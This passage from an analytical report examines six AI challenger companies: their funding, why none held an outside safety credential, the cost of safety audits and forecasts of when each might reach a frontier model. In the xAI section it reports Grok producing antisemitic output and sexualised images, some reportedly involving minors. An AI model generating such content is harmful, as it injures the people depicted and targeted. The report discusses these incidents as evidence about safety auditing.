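| Challenger | Founded | Capital raised | Lead or prominent investors | Outside safety credential when funded | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | at least $32 billion | Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity | none known | Grok series |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | about $8 billion | Greenoaks, Nvidia | none known | none |
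| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | over $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia | none known | Inkling, Inkling-Small |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | about $4.6 billion | Nvidia | none known | Beam 1.0 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | late 2025 | $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Nvidia, Google, the UK's Sovereign AI fund | none known | none |
| AMI Labs | late 2025 | $1.03 billion | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft | none known | none |

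The xAI total adds up three rounds the company announced ($6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026) and excludes debt and smaller rounds. The other totals come from FutureSearch, and some of the rounds it lists are less certain than others. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised $3 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia. Reflection's total consists of $2.13 billion in well-confirmed funding and a less certain round of about $2.5 billion from spring 2026. Thinking Machines' total excludes an undisclosed investment from Nvidia.

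Even with the uncertain rounds included, the last five companies in the table have together raised about $17 billion, roughly half of xAI's total. No outside safety audit or certificate appears in the public accounts of these rounds, though investors may have seen a private safety assessment of any of the six companies.

Most of the challengers could have afforded a safety credential. The hypothetical $100 million safety programme would take about 1% of SSI's capital, 2% of Reflection's and at most 5% of Thinking Machines'. It would be a much heavier burden for Ineffable and AMI Labs, taking 9% or 10% of their capital.

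The more important reason that none had a credential is that few were available. Brundage and colleagues write that the kind of auditing they propose did not exist in December 2025. By then, SSI had already raised $3 billion, and Thinking Machines and Reflection about $2 billion each. SSI, Ineffable and AMI Labs still have no public model, so an auditor could have examined mainly their plans, security and management. Only part of the proposed framework applies to open-weight models such as Reflection's.

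Ineffable's investors include a British government fund, which suggests another safety-linked benefit. A state that invests in young developers could reserve its money for those with a safety credential. The investment could reach a company before it had trained a model, whereas a challenger can usually win a government contract only once it has something to sell.

### Safe Superintelligence

SSI is the clearest example of a company that raised money on a safety mission without outside proof of safety. Its co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, had helped create AlexNet and the GPT models. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, SSI plans to build it without releasing intermediate products.

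SSI raised its first $1 billion within about three months of its founding. In April 2025, it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, in a round that Samaa TV says Greenoaks led. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* describes Alphabet's and Nvidia's investments as part of a wider trend of computing suppliers backing start-ups. Both companies therefore had a commercial reason to invest, whatever they thought of SSI's mission.

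Nvidia's later investment fits the same explanation. 余 reports that SSI had mainly used Google's chips, so the deal moved a prominent customer to Nvidia's hardware. 余 also speculates that Nvidia may have invested partly out of concern for safety. But in Nvidia's announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang spoke of Sutskever's past breakthroughs and his own hope for new ones.

An investor putting in billions can examine the research directly, as Nvidia did, so a shared audit would save it little. Smaller investors may then be reassured by Nvidia's decision, much as outsiders follow a well-informed investor in Holmstrom and Tirole's theory. But Nvidia mainly needed to know whether the research was worth scaling up, and an investor can be confident of that without knowing whether the finished system would be safe.

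SSI's mission may still have helped it attract some investors who wanted a stake in a company that could build powerful AI responsibly, and hire researchers who care about safety. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose staff argue that compliance work burdens start-ups, invested in SSI. These positions are compatible because a company can choose to work on safety without having to satisfy an auditor.

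For a company like SSI, an auditor's staffing requirements may matter more than the fee. FutureSearch puts SSI's headcount at around 50, which means the company has raised about $160 million per employee. Hiring the 50 safety researchers costed earlier, at about €21 million a year, would barely affect SSI's budget but would roughly double its staff. SSI might reasonably reply that its existing researchers already work on safety. An auditor would then have to decide whether their research counts towards the standard, which is harder than checking that a safety department exists.

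SSI also has less to gain from a credential than a company with customers does. It said it did not intend to sell AI products in the near future, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Brundage and colleagues name SSI as an example of a developer that business customers may not be able to pressure. A condition on chips would still affect SSI, which wants its tenfold increase in computing power within 12 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

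### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI had raised $12 billion by the end of 2024. Gizmodo reports that Grok's antisemitic output in July 2025 followed an update meant to correct what Musk saw as political bias. The incident did not prevent xAI from raising $20 billion six months later, more than the other five companies have raised in total.

By April 2026, several authorities were also investigating sexualised images generated by Grok, and SpaceX, which had owned xAI since February, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors it might lose access to some markets. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) says that some of the images involved minors and that the company faced lawsuits.

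SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses as of December, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is more than five times the hypothetical $100 million safety programme, but only part of the reserve relates to Grok. An audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose might have exposed the problem with Grok earlier, because it would cover the misuse of models to create sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. An audit limited to weapons and cyberattacks would probably have missed it, so a developer could hold a narrow safety credential and still cause serious harm.

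xAI's standing with other developers was also weak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had six members by the end of May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not one of them and does not appear to have joined before SpaceX absorbed it. It did have a written safety policy, which Brundage and colleagues include in their comparison of developers' policies, but a company's own policy is not an outside credential.

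Joining a safety coalition would not have proved much anyway. In July 2026, Nvidia announced an alliance to build and share open-source tools for AI security. 余 reports that SpaceX was a partner, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not joined. If membership of any safety coalition counted as a credential, SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have one despite Grok's record. A government that offered benefits to coalition members would have to check what each coalition requires of its members.

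Several other factors could explain xAI's fundraising. Musk was already one of the world's richest people and had built other very valuable companies, and xAI had its own large data centre. Since the merger, anyone investing in xAI has also been investing in rockets and satellites. Investors may have thought its safety record was bad but outweighed by these advantages.

At least one group of investors did examine xAI critically. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group about staff departures and Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group asked whether SpaceX should test if xAI's assets had lost value. These questions concern xAI's business, and a safety audit would do little to answer them.

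Governments and courts could still make a poor safety record expensive. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX listed the AI laws of the EU, California and New York as regulatory risks. A ban in a large market would reduce xAI's value, much as losing restricted contracts would in the investment example. A safety reputation may therefore affect a developer's value well after its first investors have funded it.

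### From funding to a frontier model

xAI is the only one of the six that has clearly reached the frontier. In July 2025, about two years after Musk announced the company, its Grok 4 model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used combination of benchmark scores. The lack of a safety credential had not kept xAI out, but staying at the frontier has been harder. FutureSearch now groups it with Google and Meta as companies struggling to keep up with the leaders.

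The two newer challengers with public models are far behind. When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it scored 41 and ranked thirteenth among roughly 100 models on the same index. Inkling's score is now 25 because Artificial Analysis later changed the scale, and the smaller Inkling-Small scored 26. In October 2026, FutureSearch compared Inkling with a top five that scored between 54 and 58.

Reflection's Beam 1.0, released on 16 October, scored 30, which is 24 points below fifth place. Publishing its models' parameters cannot explain most of that gap, because an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi scored 46. Both challengers are young companies with early models, and neither score shows how good the next model will be. But both had raised at least $2 billion before releasing these models, so capital on that scale did not quickly produce a frontier model.

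FutureSearch has forecast when five of the challengers will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. A company that keeps its models private can qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly place them at that level. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch gives SSI a one-in-ten chance of having a frontier model by November 2027.

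| Challenger | Forecast capital raised by end of 2028 | Forecast computing capacity at end of 2028 | Median date of first frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $12.5 billion | 0.29 gigawatts | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | $7.6 billion | 0.12 gigawatts | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | $8.8 billion | 0.9 gigawatts | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
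| Ineffable Intelligence | $4.5 billion | 0.16 gigawatts | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | $2.6 billion | 0.028 gigawatts | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The median dates are in the same order as the money each company has raised so far, from SSI to AMI Labs. That is not independent evidence that money decides who reaches the frontier, because the forecasters took capital and computing into account. They cite weak models, limited resources, narrow specialisation and the chance that a larger company will buy the challenger, but don't mention safety credentials. Other obstacles therefore seem more pressing today, though the forecasters may not have considered a future rule that made access to chips or contracts depend on a safety credential.

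The dates deserve little confidence. The range for SSI covers more than 11 years, and SSI keeps its research secret. A leaderboard of text models is also a poor measure of AMI Labs, whose founder, Yann LeCun, thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. FutureSearch strongly believes that OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence before any of these companies produces anything serious. If progress slows instead, challengers would have more time to catch up.

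The capital forecasts may be more useful for the argument about credentials because they imply that all these companies will have to raise more money. At the median, SSI would need about another $4.5 billion by the end of 2028 and Thinking Machines nearly $7 billion. Reflection's current rent of $150 million a month comes to $9 billion over five years, about twice its total funding so far. Its investors will have to decide again whether to fund it, possibly after governments or suppliers have attached benefits to a credential. A company that raised its first billion easily might then have trouble raising more.

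### Why the successful rounds are weak evidence

None of the six challengers had a known credential, so the table cannot be used to compare companies with and without one. The public also rarely hears about teams that investors turned down. To take invented numbers, suppose 40 teams without credentials each sought $1 billion and six got it. Even if credentials would have persuaded investors to back ten of the others, the table would still list the same six. The six rounds show that not every challenger needs a credential, but they don't show how many others failed for lack of one.

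The founders' fame also makes it harder to generalise from these companies. Musk, Sutskever and LeCun were known far beyond AI research, and Mira Murati of Thinking Machines and David Silver of Ineffable were well known within it. Investors could judge them by their past work, some of which had already made other investors rich. Reflection is a partial exception, since its co-founder Misha Laskin was less well known to the public, but he had worked at Google DeepMind. A capable team with no such record might gain much more from an independent certificate.

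A founder's personal reputation for safety, as distinct from a credential, may have influenced some investors. Sutskever had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI before he started SSI. LeCun is a prominent critic of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and AMI Labs still raised $1.03 billion. Investors evidently did not demand a particular attitude to AI risk, though each company may have attracted investors who agreed with its founder.

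The main limitation of this evidence is the timing of the rounds. Nearly all of them closed before President Trump's June 2026 order on testing new models and before the FRONTIER Act reached the House. Nvidia announced its investment in SSI four days after the bill was introduced. A credential would have brought these companies no reserved contracts or priority for chips, so investors had no reason to pay for benefits it might bring. Their decisions help show whether investors value a credential for its own sake, but offer little evidence of what investors would do if a challenger without one could not buy chips.

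Money was also unusually easy to raise. Investors who expect a very large return can overlook a missing credential, as in the example with a $300 billion payoff, but they might be stricter if AI share prices fell. A fairer test would compare funding before and after a safety-linked benefit took effect, for companies that depended on it and companies that did not, as Jia, Jin and Wagman did for Europe's privacy law. Insurers could provide another test by publishing what they would charge the same developer with and without an audit.
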